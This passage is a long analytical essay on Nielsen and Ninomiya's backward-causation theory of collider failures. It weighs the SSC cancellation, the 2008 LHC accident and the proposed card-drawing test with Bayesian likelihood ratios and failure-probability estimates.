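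Yet Carroll defended them for starting with a speculative but well-defined idea and working out its consequences, which he called "perfectly scientific". The blogger Peter Woit, quoted in Aaronson's *A little experiment*, described the other online reactions as "unremittingly hostile". Carroll's two judgements are compatible, because a low prior is a good reason to expect a theory to fail but doesn't make the theory meaningless or its predictions impossible to check.

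### What came before the theory and what came after

| Date | Event | Place in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Congress cancels the SSC | Failure, 14 years before the theory |
| July 2007 | Nielsen and Ninomiya publish their proposal about the LHC | The prediction |
| September 2008 | An accident damages the LHC and delays it by about a year | Failure, after the theory |
| November 2009 | A piece of bread, apparently dropped by a bird, causes a short circuit that interrupts the LHC's cooling | Brief failure, after the theory |
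| July 2012 | ATLAS and CMS announce the discovery of the Higgs | Success, after the theory |
| June 2026 | CERN shuts the LHC down for an upgrade after it has made tens of millions of Higgs particles | Success, after the theory |

The SSC is a case of accommodation, because Nielsen and Ninomiya already knew it had been cancelled when they framed the theory. At first they made only modest claims for it as evidence. In November 2007 they said that one might "(almost)" take it as evidence, and *Test of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* (February 2008) describes it as weak experimental evidence. The 2008 paper also warns that the LHC "may be in danger of being closed under mysterious circumstances". The LHC accident happened seven months later. In 2009 Nielsen stressed that the prediction came after the SSC's cancellation but before the accident.

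The accident and the bread therefore both came after the prediction, though that doesn't settle how improbable they were for ordinary reasons. But neither was quite what Nielsen and Ninomiya had predicted. In their theory, Higgs particles make a history improbable, and a delay only postpones the production of most of them. A collider that starts a year late and then runs for many years makes nearly as many as one that starts on time.

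### How many Higgs particles are too many?

Predicting when the LHC should have failed requires a value for C. Nielsen and Ninomiya first estimated that a single Higgs particle with a normal lifetime would make a history about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, times less probable. They reasoned that Higgs particles would therefore decay early, by a kind of prearranged accident, so the factor for each particle would be no smaller than about 1/100. A few might still be made, and an earlier collider might already have made some, but the LHC should be "stopped quickly, before having made more than a few Higgs particles".

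The Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, soon made this untenable. Nobody had yet detected the Higgs particle, but if its mass was what Nielsen expected, the Tevatron had produced about 10,000 by early 2010 without being stopped. Nielsen therefore had to "withdraw", as he put it, to the position that only a much larger number would have a visible effect.

Nielsen expressed the strength of the effect as a critical number of Higgs particles, M, where C^N = e^(−N/M). Making M of them reduces the probability of a history by a factor of about 2.7. He estimated M from the accident, after which CERN had restarted the LHC at half the planned energy for safety. He calculated that at full energy it would have made about 300,000 Higgs particles in its first 18 months. If the universe had been arranged to avoid these, M should be about 300,000.

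Nielsen called this argument "very weak". It is also circular if the accident is used as evidence, because the estimate assumes that the theory explains the accident. But it gave him a number that the LHC could exceed. If the collider ever made appreciably more than 300,000 Higgs particles, he wrote, "we should essentially consider it a falsification of our model". He and Ninomiya had accepted a similar condition in 2007, when they proposed drawing a card to decide whether the LHC should run. If the card allowed it to run freely, they would have to give up their theory unless an accident stopped the collider.

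The LHC probably reached Nielsen's limit at about the time physicists used it to discover the Higgs. Physicists measure the collisions a collider has delivered in inverse femtobarns, and Nielsen assumed that each inverse femtobarn would yield 30,000 Higgs particles at full energy and at most half as many at half energy. By July 2012, the ATLAS and CMS detectors had each collected about 10 inverse femtobarns at around half energy. At the maximum of 15,000 Higgs particles per inverse femtobarn, that makes 150,000 in each detector, or 300,000 in all.

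The machine then went far beyond this. According to heise online's *Large Hadron Collider enters winter break*, it made about three million Higgs particles in 2017 alone. The CERN Courier (2026) reports that it had delivered nearly 550 inverse femtobarns by the end of June 2026. ATLAS and CMS each receive that amount, according to Hattersley's *LHC delivers a record number of particle collisions in 2025* (2025). At Nielsen's rate of 30,000 Higgs particles per inverse femtobarn, collisions in the two detectors have produced about 33 million, 110 times his limit. Most decay in ways that the detectors can't distinguish from other collisions. The true total is probably higher, because the production rate was greater than he assumed.

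Suppose f is one in ten, so the chance hypothesis gives the LHC a 90% probability of working. On the bad-luck theory with M at 300,000, C^N is e^(−110), and the probability that the LHC makes 33 million Higgs particles is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. Its success therefore favours chance over this version of the theory by about 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 1, whereas the accident could have favoured the theory by at most 10 to 1. The strange hypothesis is supported by the loose description "the collider had an accident" but refuted once the description includes the Higgs particles, as with the coin that lands heads nineteen times and tails once.

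*LHC card games* (2010) raises a possible defense of the bad-luck theory. If every possible outcome happens in some parallel universe, then the LHC works in at least one of them, even if the theory is true. This doesn't help the theory, because the LHC's success was already possible under it, though extremely improbable. If there are parallel universes, someone who accepts the theory should still expect to be in one where the machine failed.

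Nielsen still defended the theory in *Influence from Future, Arguments*, written for a 2014 conference volume. By then ATLAS and CMS had found the Higgs, and the number of Higgs particles produced had passed the limit he had set four years earlier. He included the bad luck of both colliders in a longer list of coincidences that he thought pointed to influence from the future, though he described the LHC's bad luck as "too little". He suggested that the theory could still explain the continued delay in reaching full energy, which CERN had put off until 2015. He also imagined that a truly serious failure, perhaps the following year, would convince humanity.

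### What a weaker effect would save and cost

The theory can survive the LHC if C is closer to 1. Nielsen said in 2010 that one could "screw up" the critical number a bit if the LHC made too many Higgs particles. The table below shows the effect of moving C closer to 1, again with f at one in ten. It assumes that the 2008 accident prevented 300,000 Higgs particles, as in Nielsen's estimate, and that the SSC would have made 270 million. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio in favour of the theory over chance.

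| Critical number M | Probability that the LHC makes 33 million Higgs particles | Support from the 2008 accident | Support from the SSC's cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2.3 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in 6,700 | 1.09 | 10 |
| 33 million | 77% | 1.008 | 10 |
| 300 million | 89% | 1.001 | 2.1 |

If M is 33 million, the LHC's success is hardly surprising. But then the accident, the best-known event that the theory had seemed to predict, gives the theory almost no support. Avoiding 300,000 Higgs particles makes a history less than 1% more probable when it takes 33 million to make a real difference. Even at Nielsen's own value of 300,000, the support is only 2.3, much less than the maximum of 10, because the accident prevented only a small part of the Higgs production the machine was capable of.

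The SSC is the exception, because if it would have made 270 million Higgs particles, an effect too weak to stop the LHC could still have been strong enough to stop the SSC. That figure comes from multiplying the inputs in Nielsen's 2010 paper: 1,000 inverse femtobarns, 30,000 Higgs particles for each, and a rate up to nine times higher because of the SSC's greater energy. Nielsen got much smaller totals, partly through a multiplication error, and used 3 million in his final calculation. He wrote that the theory would in practice be falsified if the LHC ever made more Higgs particles than the SSC would have. The LHC passed the 3 million mark years ago but hasn't yet reached 270 million.

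So a bad-luck theory is still possible if M is between about 33 million and 270 million. But its support comes entirely from a cancellation that Nielsen and Ninomiya knew about beforehand, and M is chosen to fit the LHC's later success. Anyone who had considered the whole range of values before the LHC ran would have had to divide the theory's prior probability among them. If they had spread it evenly over the powers of ten from 1 to a trillion, the LHC's success would leave about 40% of the theory's original probability, nearly all of it on values for which the theory doesn't explain the 2008 accident.

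This weaker theory would at least make a new prediction. Nikhef's *Final run for the current LHC accelerator (but more to come)* says the upgraded collider should start in 2030 and deliver ten times as many collisions over its lifetime. At the same production rate, it would make about 330 million Higgs particles. If M is 33 million, the upgraded machine would have only about one chance in 2,400 of making them all. Its chance of failing would be about 13% if M is a billion and 10.3% if M is ten billion, compared with 10% for ordinary reasons alone. As M grows, the theory becomes harder to refute, but only because its predictions approach those of the chance hypothesis.

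Nielsen and Nagao (2023) later argued, in *What gives a "theory of Initial Conditions"?*, that after a long time an imaginary part of the action has practically no visible effect except on how the universe began. They no longer mention colliders, but still believe that such a theory has "a good chance to be the truth". They cite as support a long period of rapid expansion in the early universe and the universe's low entropy, or high degree of order. Cosmologists had accepted both long before, so this is accommodation again, and no machine that CERN could build would test the theory.

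## How improbable the two collider failures were

The figures so far for how much a failed collider supports the bad-luck theory assume that f, the probability of failure for ordinary reasons, is one in ten. They depend heavily on that assumption, because a failure can multiply the theory's odds by at most 1/f. If f were one in a million, a single failure could bring a theory with a prior of one in a million up to about even odds. Nielsen and Ninomiya (2009), in *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!*, admit that f is very difficult to estimate. It is easier to estimate for the SSC, because many other large American projects have also been cancelled.

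### Why Congress cancelled the American collider

Within days of the October 1993 vote, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) listed the likely causes in *Looking Back* (1993). The expected cost had risen from a little over $4 billion to nearly $11 billion, and Congress was under heavy pressure to reduce the budget deficit. Other countries had contributed little. Officials could not show House critics an adequate system for tracking what they had spent. Of the 113 first-term House members who voted, 81 opposed the collider, and many of them had won their seats by promising to cut spending.

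Historians have added to this list without changing it much. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, emphasized the end of the Cold War, which shifted the government's priorities in science. After further research, Riordan (2016), in *A Bridge Too Far*, concluded that the project was too large and expensive for one country. He thinks a smaller collider at Fermilab, an existing laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived and found the Higgs long ago.

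One can't multiply the chances of these causes, because they contributed to one another. The Reagan administration had launched the project to restore American leadership in particle physics, which made it awkward to ask other countries to pay for a junior role. The end of the Cold War left military engineers looking for work. The collider laboratory recruited many of them, and their methods clashed with the physicists'. Congress funded the project one year at a time and usually gave less than the laboratory had asked for, which delayed construction and raised the cost further.

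The LHC survived similar troubles. Its cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. But CERN answers to a council of its member states that generally works by consensus, so the LHC never faced a yearly vote on whether to continue. The American Physical Society reported a later disagreement over whether rising costs killed the SSC, since other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still secured the money to finish. To estimate f, however, one needs to know how often comparable projects fail, whichever cause was decisive for the SSC.

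### How often large projects fail

The SSC belonged to the US Department of Energy. *Opportunity to Improve Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lists the 80 projects that the department had classed as major since 1980. Thirty-one had ended before completion, 15 were complete and 34 were still under way. The figures below exclude the SSC, because its own outcome should not count towards an estimate of its chances.

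| Comparison group, without the SSC | Projects | Ended early | Most that the SSC's cancellation could multiply the theory's odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major projects | 79 | 30 | 2.6 |
| Accelerators for basic research | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Original cost estimate above $1 billion | 6 | 3 | 2 |

None of these groups is ideal. The full list includes coal plants and nuclear weapons factories, which the government abandoned for reasons that would not apply to a collider. The accelerators are more similar, but one cancellation in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 50%. The rates could also be too low, because some of the 34 unfinished projects may have failed later. And a project can fail after completion. The department spent $234 million on a building for making and examining reactor fuel, then used it for storage and offices because Congress had ended the reactor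 program. Still, it's hard to argue from this record that f was much below one in ten for the SSC, and it may have been closer to one in two.

A further problem for the bad-luck theory is that the colliders that would make the most Higgs particles are also the largest and most expensive, and so the most likely to lose their funding for ordinary reasons. Even if nothing arranged their failures, one should expect them to fail more often than machines that would make few Higgs particles.

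By the summer of 1993, f was higher still. In June, Jim Chapman, a Texas congressman who strongly supported the collider, said that keeping its funding all the way through "would be a miracle". Someone who believes the bad-luck theory could object that influence from the future had already acted by then. Nielsen and Ninomiya raise the possibility that the collapse of the Soviet Union was a major factor in the cancellation, which on their theory would make the collapse a huge effect of influence from the future. The believer might then argue that the improbability of the Soviet collapse should count in the theory's favour too.

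It shouldn't. Because the bad-luck theory leaves the relative chances of different kinds of failure unchanged, the likelihood ratio is the same for every route to failure:

P(route | bad-luck theory) / P(route | chance) = 1 / [f + (1 − f) × C^N]

where C^N is, as before, the factor by which the Higgs particles would reduce the weight of a history. The probability of the route itself has dropped out, and the ratio can't exceed 1/f, where f covers every way of failing. Suppose that f is one in three and that a cancellation brought about by the end of the Cold War had a probability of only one in a thousand. If the theory makes failure certain, it raises the probability of that cancellation to three in a thousand, so the cancellation supports the theory by a factor of three, not a thousand. A dull cancellation over an ordinary budget dispute would have supported it just as much.

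### From a bad joint to a year's delay

The accident at the LHC happened on 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beams, while CERN was testing the electrical circuits in one of the machine's eight sectors. The magnets that steer the beams are superconducting, so their cables carry current without resistance when liquid helium keeps them cold enough. CERN (2008) published a summary of its inquiry that October.

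As the current rose towards 9,000 amperes, the connection between two magnets developed a resistance, and within a second the voltage across it reached 1 volt. The power supply shut off, as it should have. Within another second, an electric arc punctured the vessel holding the helium, and helium escaped into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. Relief valves released the helium into the tunnel, but not fast enough to keep the pressure down. The pressure tore some of the magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor, and those magnets pulled others out of position.

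CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) reports that the arc spread soot through the beam pipes and that chips of insulation travelled much further. CERN had to bring 53 magnets to the surface for cleaning, repair or replacement. It also decided to install many more relief valves and a new warning system that needed about 160 km of cable. CERN planned to have the sector ready for power by the end of June 2009. It restarted the machine that November, and according to Physics Today's *Did design flaws doom the LHC* (2010), the first full scientific run began more than a year late.

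The accident involved a bad joint, an arc, an escape of helium, inadequate valves, broken anchors and contaminated pipes, but only the bad joint was very unlikely. A joint that fails while carrying thousands of amperes is likely to produce an arc, an arc beside a helium vessel is likely to puncture it, and so on. If the joint had a probability of 1% and each of the five later steps had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.01 × 0.9⁵, or about one in 170. Someone could make the accident look miraculous by giving all six steps a probability of 1% and multiplying, which gives one in a trillion. That treats the steps as independent, the same mistake as squaring the risk of one cot death to get the risk of two in the same family.

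The valves show the dependence most clearly. At its peak, the helium release was about ten times as fast as the worst case CERN had designed the valves for. They had been too small from the start, so given a release that large, their failure required no further bad luck.

The machine has about 10,000 joints like the bad one. If each had one chance in 100,000 of being dangerously bad, the chance that at least one was dangerously bad was about 10%. If each had one chance in 10,000, it was 63%. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth, because the arc destroyed the joint. CERN wrote that the precise origin of the fault "will always remain speculative", although its engineers produced similar defects in the laboratory by departing far from the proper procedure.

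Some evidence suggests that the risk was not tiny. The ultrasonic equipment for inspecting the joints did not work fully until the job was nearly done. In the last sector, inspectors could use it on most of the joints, and they found and repaired a defective one. The day before the accident, sensors in the damaged sector recorded a slight rise in temperature, a sign of the faulty joint that people recognised only afterwards. Lucio Rossi, who had overseen the production of the magnets, concluded that the accident resulted from poor design and inadequate quality control and was not a freak event. He had the benefit of hindsight, and CERN's director general said in October 2008 that nobody had foreseen the accident. But an unforeseen accident can still be fairly probable if nobody has checked for the fault that causes it.

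The relevant probability may be that of losing a year for any reason, rather than that of an explosion. On the bad-luck theory, an accident matters only because of the Higgs particles it prevents, so a year lost to late deliveries counts as much as a year lost to an explosion. Of the 13 finished Energy Department projects for which GAO gives both planned and actual completion dates, ten were at least a year late. If the LHC had the same chance of losing a year, the accident could multiply the theory's odds by at most 1.3. That limit is probably too low, because most of those delays occurred during construction, and the LHC was already late when it broke down. It's fairer to use the chance that a finished machine loses another year, for which one in ten is a reasonable guess.

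### Miraculocity and submiracles

Nielsen and Ninomiya measure how remarkable a failure would be by its "miraculocity", defined as −ln f, the negative natural logarithm of the failure's probability f. A failure with a probability of one in ten has a miraculocity of 2.3, and one with a probability of one in 10,000 has 9.2.

They picture a large miracle as a series of small misfortunes, or "submiracles", each of which could easily happen by itself. Their examples are a watchman who has drunk a bit too much, excessive resistance in a connection between superconducting cables, and an accident in the difficult part of the tunnel under the Jura mountains. Miraculocity is logarithmic, so the miraculocities of independent submiracles add up. Three independent misfortunes, each with a probability of one in 20, have a miraculocity of 3 each and 9 together.

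When misfortunes depend on one another, their total miraculocity is the sum of −ln of the probability of each given the earlier ones. If the six steps of the 2008 accident were independent and had a probability of 1% each, the total would be 27.6. With the more realistic figures above, it is 5.1, and the bad joint accounts for 4.6 of that.

The miraculocity of a failure also depends on every way the machine could have failed. If a drunken watchman, a bad joint and a fire would each have stopped the machine, then the probability of failure, f, is roughly the sum of their probabilities, so the failure's miraculocity is lower than that of any one of them. Adding up the submiracles in the accident that actually happened therefore exaggerates how remarkable the failure was.

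According to Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory, if a machine could fail in several ways, influence from the future is most likely to cause the failure that needs the fewest submiracles. This makes the theory hard to confirm, because the failures it predicts are mostly ordinary ones that engineers and historians can explain without it.

### When f is itself uncertain

Suppose that two equally credible engineers estimate the chance of a serious breakdown, one at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in a million. Someone relying on both should use the ordinary average, about 1 in 200, rather than the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 1 in 10,000. The lower estimate hardly affects the ordinary average. If the machine then breaks down, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the first engineer was right.

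Nielsen and Ninomiya work out a general version of this. They assume that ln f follows a normal distribution with mean ln f₀ and standard deviation s, where f₀ is the best estimate. Writing x for ln f and m for ln f₀, the expected value of f is

⟨f⟩ = ∫ eˣ × [1/(s√(2π))] × e^(−(x − m)²/(2s²)) dx

One can rearrange the two exponents by completing the square:

x − (x − m)²/(2s²) = m + s²/2 − (x − m − s²)²/(2s²)

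The last term gives another normal curve of the same width, centred on m + s², and the area under it is 1. Only the constant part remains:

⟨f⟩ = f₀ × e^(s²/2)

Taking logarithms gives what Nielsen and Ninomiya call the "remarkableness" of the failure:

−ln⟨f⟩ = |ln f₀| − s²/2

Uncertainty therefore always makes a failure less remarkable, and doubling s makes the correction four times as large. In the table, the best estimate is 1 in 10,000, and "a factor of 10" means that s is ln 10, or about 2.3. This gives about a two in three chance that f lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

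| Uncertainty in f | Expected f by the formula | Remarkableness by the formula | Expected f if values above 1 count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A factor of 3 | 1 in 5,500 | 8.6 | 1 in 5,500 |
| A factor of 10 | 1 in 700 | 6.6 | 1 in 720 |
| A factor of 30 | 1 in 31 | 3.4 | 1 in 88 |
| A factor of 100 | 4.0 | −1.4 | 1 in 24 |

In the last row the formula gives a probability of 4, which is impossible. The normal distribution for ln f has no upper limit, so it includes values of f above 1. Nielsen and Ninomiya noticed this but assumed the error was negligible. It is small when the uncertainty is a factor of 10, but at a factor of 100 these impossible values dominate the average, even though their total probability is only 2%. The formula gives a probability above 1 when the uncertainty exceeds a factor of about 73. Counting every value of f above 1 as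 certain failure gives a probability of 1 in 24, and leaving those values out gives 1 in 53.

With either correction, the uncertainty about f removes nearly all the support that a failure would give the theory if the best estimate were exact. If f were exactly 1 in 10,000, a failure could raise a theory's probability from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100. If f is uncertain by a factor of 100 and its expected value is 1 in 24, the same failure could raise that probability only to about 1 in 42,000. Nielsen and Ninomiya estimate that their theory, if true, would stop the LHC with a probability of two thirds, which reduces these gains by a third.

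After a failure, people should also revise their estimate of how likely the machine was to fail. Nielsen and Ninomiya note that we would tend to believe f had been high all along. On the chance hypothesis, the centre of the distribution for ln f moves up by s². If f is uncertain by a factor of 10, this shift raises the best estimate of f from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50. Rossi made much the same adjustment when he decided that the accident was not a freak event.

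An accident therefore gives little support to a theory that predicted it if nobody can estimate the accident's probability, f, or rule out that f is high. But if everyone agreed that f was below 1 in 10,000 and disagreed only about how far below, a failure could still multiply the theory's odds by at least 10,000. No such agreement was possible for a first-of-its-kind machine with thousands of hand-made joints.

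### When the engineers' calculation may be wrong

CERN probably could not have settled the matter by calculating a very low f beforehand, because the argument of Ord and colleagues about flawed calculations also applies to breakdowns. Suppose that engineers put the risk of a breakdown at one in a million, but there is a one in 100 chance that their reasoning is seriously flawed, and a one in ten chance of a breakdown if it is. The overall probability of a breakdown is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw. A breakdown could therefore multiply the bad-luck theory's odds by about 1,000, rather than by a million.

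A one in 100 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would need retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dose errors in roughly 1% to 2% of cases. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, largely because of mistakes in rounding and copying.

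An argument can also fail when its arithmetic is correct. Ord and colleagues separate the calculation from the theory behind it and from the model, which applies the theory to a particular case. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The relief valves at CERN were a similar failure, because the engineers calculated their size from a model of the worst possible accident that was far too mild.

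Ord and colleagues argue that a flawed calculation of an extremely low risk is more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it, because practically any value other than the calculated one is higher. The s²/2 correction arises for the same reason, because an error that makes f a hundred times larger changes the average much more than one that makes it a hundred times smaller.

Ord and his co-authors considered a different risk, that the LHC would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When Ord presented the argument at a conference in 2008, Mangano objected that a one in 1,000 chance of error could be applied "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that the analysis should apply only to experiments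 that put humanity's existence at risk.

Mangano's objection is serious when the possible outcome is the end of the world. The chance of an error has to be multiplied by the chance of disaster if there is an error, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how large the second number is. It could be so small that the product is negligible. A breakdown is different, because complicated new machines often break down, even when their designers expected them to work. The argument is therefore better supported when applied to the 2008 accident than in the case it was devised for.

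Engineers can reduce the chance of error by checking the same risk in independent ways. If two arguments each have one chance in 100 of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and in the example above the probability of a breakdown falls to about one in 90,000. A long record of similar machines would reduce the chance of error even more. The LHC had no such record in 2008, and CERN could have produced one only by building more colliders. Nielsen and Ninomiya preferred to replace the accident with an event of known probability, such as drawing a particular card from a shuffled pack.

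## The proposal to test the theory by drawing a card

The experiment needed only a stack of cards and a commitment from CERN to obey the one drawn. Most of the cards would let the collider run freely, a tiny fraction would restrict it, and the most restrictive would close it. A closed collider makes no Higgs particles, so on the bad-luck theory the closing card should be drawn more often than chance would predict.

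Nielsen and Ninomiya first chose the size of the pack by analogy with particle searches. They put the chance of a 5-sigma peak at one in two million and reasoned that physicists would accept such a peak even after looking in ten places. Drawing a card that closed the collider, with a chance of one in 200,000, should be just as convincing. The collider cost about 3.3 billion Swiss francs, so the average loss from the draw would be about 17,000 francs. By 2009 they had settled on a chance of about one in a million, which reduces the average loss to 3,300 francs.

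Nielsen and Ninomiya proposed using cards mainly because everyone would know the odds. After an accident, people can always blame poor construction or bad diplomacy. They argue that nobody could have blamed the budget if a card had closed the American collider.

In 2008 Nielsen and Ninomiya proposed cards that would limit the beam energy, the rate of collisions or the number of years of running, instead of closing the machine for good. The mildest limits would be the most common. If the chance of each energy limit rises with the square of the energy it allows, the average restriction reduces the beam energy by a quarter. If the total chance of drawing a restriction is one in a million, the expected loss is then roughly 600 francs, though they give a figure of the order of 100. A restriction would also show how strong the effect was, because influence from the future would probably produce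 the mildest limit that was enough. They also suggested using a pack shuffled years earlier to find out how far back the influence could reach.

### How failures divide between the card and an accident

Let p be the probability of drawing the closing card and f, as before, the probability of an ordinary failure. Suppose the theory is true and the effect is strong enough to rule out a working collider. The only histories left are those with the card and those with an accident. The theory doesn't change their relative chances, so they remain in the ratio p:f:

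P(card | theory) = p / (p + f)

P(accident | theory) = f / (p + f)

These formulas hold when p is small. Otherwise f has to be multiplied by 1 − p, since an accident can stop the machine only if the card has not already done so.

If p is one in a million and f is one in ten, the closing card has one chance in 100,000 of coming up, even if the theory is true. An accident would almost certainly stop the machine instead. Nielsen and Ninomiya acknowledge this and say that p must be at least as large as f for the game to prevent damage.

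*LHC card games* objects that nothing in the theory makes the closing card a more likely way to stop the collider than a terrorist bombing. This is correct, but the ratio p:f accounts for it, because f includes terrorism and every other disaster. The objection does show why adding one card to a very large pack would offer almost no protection.

### When the game would pay for itself

Nielsen and Ninomiya wanted to protect the collider and the people near it, as well as test their theory. If a card closed the collider, CERN would lose only the machine, but an explosion could also kill people. They measured losses in units of the collider's value, so closing it is a loss of 1 and an accident is a loss of 1 + d, where d is the extra damage. They guessed that d was between 1 and 10. A war between CERN's member states would make d much larger, but they thought that example was exaggerated.

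If r is the prior probability of the theory, the average cost is

p + f(d + 1) + r × [p/(p + f) + (d + 1) × f/(p + f)]

The first two terms are the ordinary risks from the card and from accidents. The rest is the loss to expect if the theory is true. Writing x for p + f, one can rearrange the total as

x + r + fd + frd/x

Only the first and last terms depend on p. A more probable closing card raises the first term, because CERN is more likely to lose its collider for nothing. It lowers the last term, because the card is more likely to forestall an accident. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, so x² = frd and

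p = −f + √(f·r·d)

This is positive only if r is greater than f/d. If it is negative, it is best not to play. More generally, a closing card with probability p lowers the average cost only if p + f is less than rd.

The game is worthwhile when, for example, r is one in a million, d is 10 and f is one in ten million. The square root is then one in a million, and the best value of p is 9 in ten million, or one card in a pack of about 1.1 million. Playing the game reduces the average loss from about 40,000 francs to about 13,000.

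If f is one in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the formula gives a negative p, so CERN shouldn't play. A closing card with a chance of one in a million would add 3,300 francs to the average loss and save only 33 francs by preventing accidents. To justify the game, someone would have to give the theory a prior of more than one in 10,000.

Even one in 1,000 may be a low estimate of f. It is much lower than the one in ten used earlier for an early breakdown, but this formula assumes an accident far worse than the one in 2008, which would destroy the whole collider and cause further damage equal to ten times its value.

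### Would the card convince anyone?

The physicist Ted Bunn, in *Is the LHC doomed by signals from the future?*, argues that the experiment could never be a good test. First, drawing the closing card must be more likely than all the ordinary ways of losing the collider combined, because otherwise one of those will probably happen instead. Second, drawing the card must be less likely than the theory is to be true, or the result won't overcome people's initial doubts. With a pack of ten cards, for example, almost everyone would attribute the result to luck.

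Bunn attributes the second condition to a small calculation that he leaves out. If the theory made the card certain, drawing it would have a likelihood ratio of 1/p. The odds of the theory, initially about r to 1, would become r/p, which is greater than 1 only if p is less than r. But an accident could stop the machine instead, so the theory gives the card a probability of only p/(p + f). Dividing this by p gives the correct likelihood ratio:

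P(card | theory) / P(card | chance) = 1 / (p + f)

The theory therefore becomes more likely to be true than false only if p + f is less than r. Together with the first condition, this requires f < p < r. Someone would have to think, before the draw, that Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory was more probable than every ordinary disaster that could end the LHC. Carroll put the theory's prior probability at less than one in a million.

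The table assumes a prior of exactly one in a million. The last column gives the factor by which the theory's odds change if CERN draws an ordinary card.

| Ordinary failure, f | Closing card, p | Chance of the card if the theory is true | Support from the card | Theory's probability after the card | Effect of an ordinary card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99999 |
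| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% | 500,000 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9 in 10 million | 90% | 1 million | 50% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 99% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

The first row is the most surprising. Nielsen and Ninomiya wrote that drawing one particular card from a million would "essentially mean that our model must be true", but if f is one in ten, the card supports the theory by a factor of only ten, because drawing it would have been nearly as improbable if the theory were true. Adding more ordinary cards doesn't help, because once p is far below f, making the card rarer reduces its probability on both hypotheses by the same factor.

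An accident has the same likelihood ratio, 1/(p + f), because the theory raises the chance of every kind of failure by the same factor. So if everyone knew f, a card would be no stronger evidence than a fire or a bad joint.

In the fourth row, which uses the figures from the case in which the game is worth playing, drawing the card only brings the theory to even odds. The game can be worth playing even when the card would leave the theory improbable, because CERN may reasonably insure itself against a theory that it thinks is probably false. This happens when p + f lies between r and rd.

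Whether the test could work depends on the theory's prior probability, although Bunn calls the test impossible "even in principle". Someone who gave the theory a 1% chance, and put the chance of the collider failing for other reasons (f) at one in 1,000, could use a pack in which one card in 200 closed the collider. If the theory were true, that card would come up 83% of the time, and drawing it would raise the theory's probability to about 63%. But the expected cost of a chance closure would be about 16 million francs, and CERN's physicists would have to accept a risk of closure five times as large as all the others combined. They would probably refuse, because the theory's own inventors called it extremely unlikely.

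Milder cards would make that risk easier to accept, but they wouldn't make the test more convincing. A card that makes the physicists lose one week of running can be fairly common without doing much harm, but then they could easily draw it by chance even if the theory is false.

### Can the game only succeed?

In 2009 Nielsen and Ninomiya argued that CERN would gain whichever card was drawn. An ordinary card would "almost kill" their theory at practically no expense. A card restricting the collider would set it back, but would reveal backward causation, which they thought might be a greater discovery than the Higgs.

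The first half of this argument fails if p is far below f, because the theory then predicts an ordinary card too, followed by an accident. In the first row of the table, an ordinary card lowers the theory's odds by one part in 100,000. An ordinary card counts heavily against the theory only if p is much larger than f, as in the last row, where it divides the odds by about 100. That test would require CERN to take a one in ten chance of closing its collider.

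Nielsen and Ninomiya's own estimate of the strength of the effect further limits how much an ordinary card could count against the theory. They didn't know how powerful a machine had to be before the future would interfere with it. They assumed the threshold lay between the Tevatron's beam energy, 1 TeV (1,000 GeV), and the 20 TeV planned for the American collider, and spread its probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. The LHC's 7 TeV is about two thirds of the way along that scale, so even if the theory was true, there was one chance in three that nothing would interfere with the LHC. An ordinary card could therefore cut the theory's odds only to about a third of their previous value, however large p was.

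They had used beam energy only as an example. If the collision rate had been the relevant measure, the LHC would have been well above the threshold, because CERN designed it for ten times the American collider's rate.

Nielsen and Ninomiya's own condition for giving up the theory implies that, after an ordinary card, the real test would be whether the collider worked. The astronomer Plait (2009), in *Are We Alone*, proposed the simpler test of turning the machine on. When p is much smaller than f, this test refutes the theory just as well and adds no risk. The LHC went on to make tens of millions of Higgs particles, which would count just as heavily against the theory if nobody had proposed drawing cards.

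The second half of the argument has a similar problem. Nielsen and Ninomiya admit that CERN might draw a restriction by chance even though the theory is false. It would then lose part of its collider and mistakenly believe in backward causation. They propose keeping p small, which does make this outcome unlikely before the draw. But in the first row of the table, chance is still the better explanation by 100,000 to 1 after the closing card has come up, so the "fantastic discovery" would almost certainly be a mistake.

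A third possible explanation is cheating, which could also explain Soal's card-guessing scores. Nielsen and Ninomiya wrote that only a card magician or a theory like theirs could produce one particular card out of two million. If p and r are both one in a million and there is one chance in 10,000 that somebody rigs the draw to close the collider, then cheating is at least a hundred times as probable as the theory after the card comes up. CERN could reduce the risk by drawing in public or using a quantum random number generator, but it would have to keep the chance of cheating below r as well.

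### What a known probability adds

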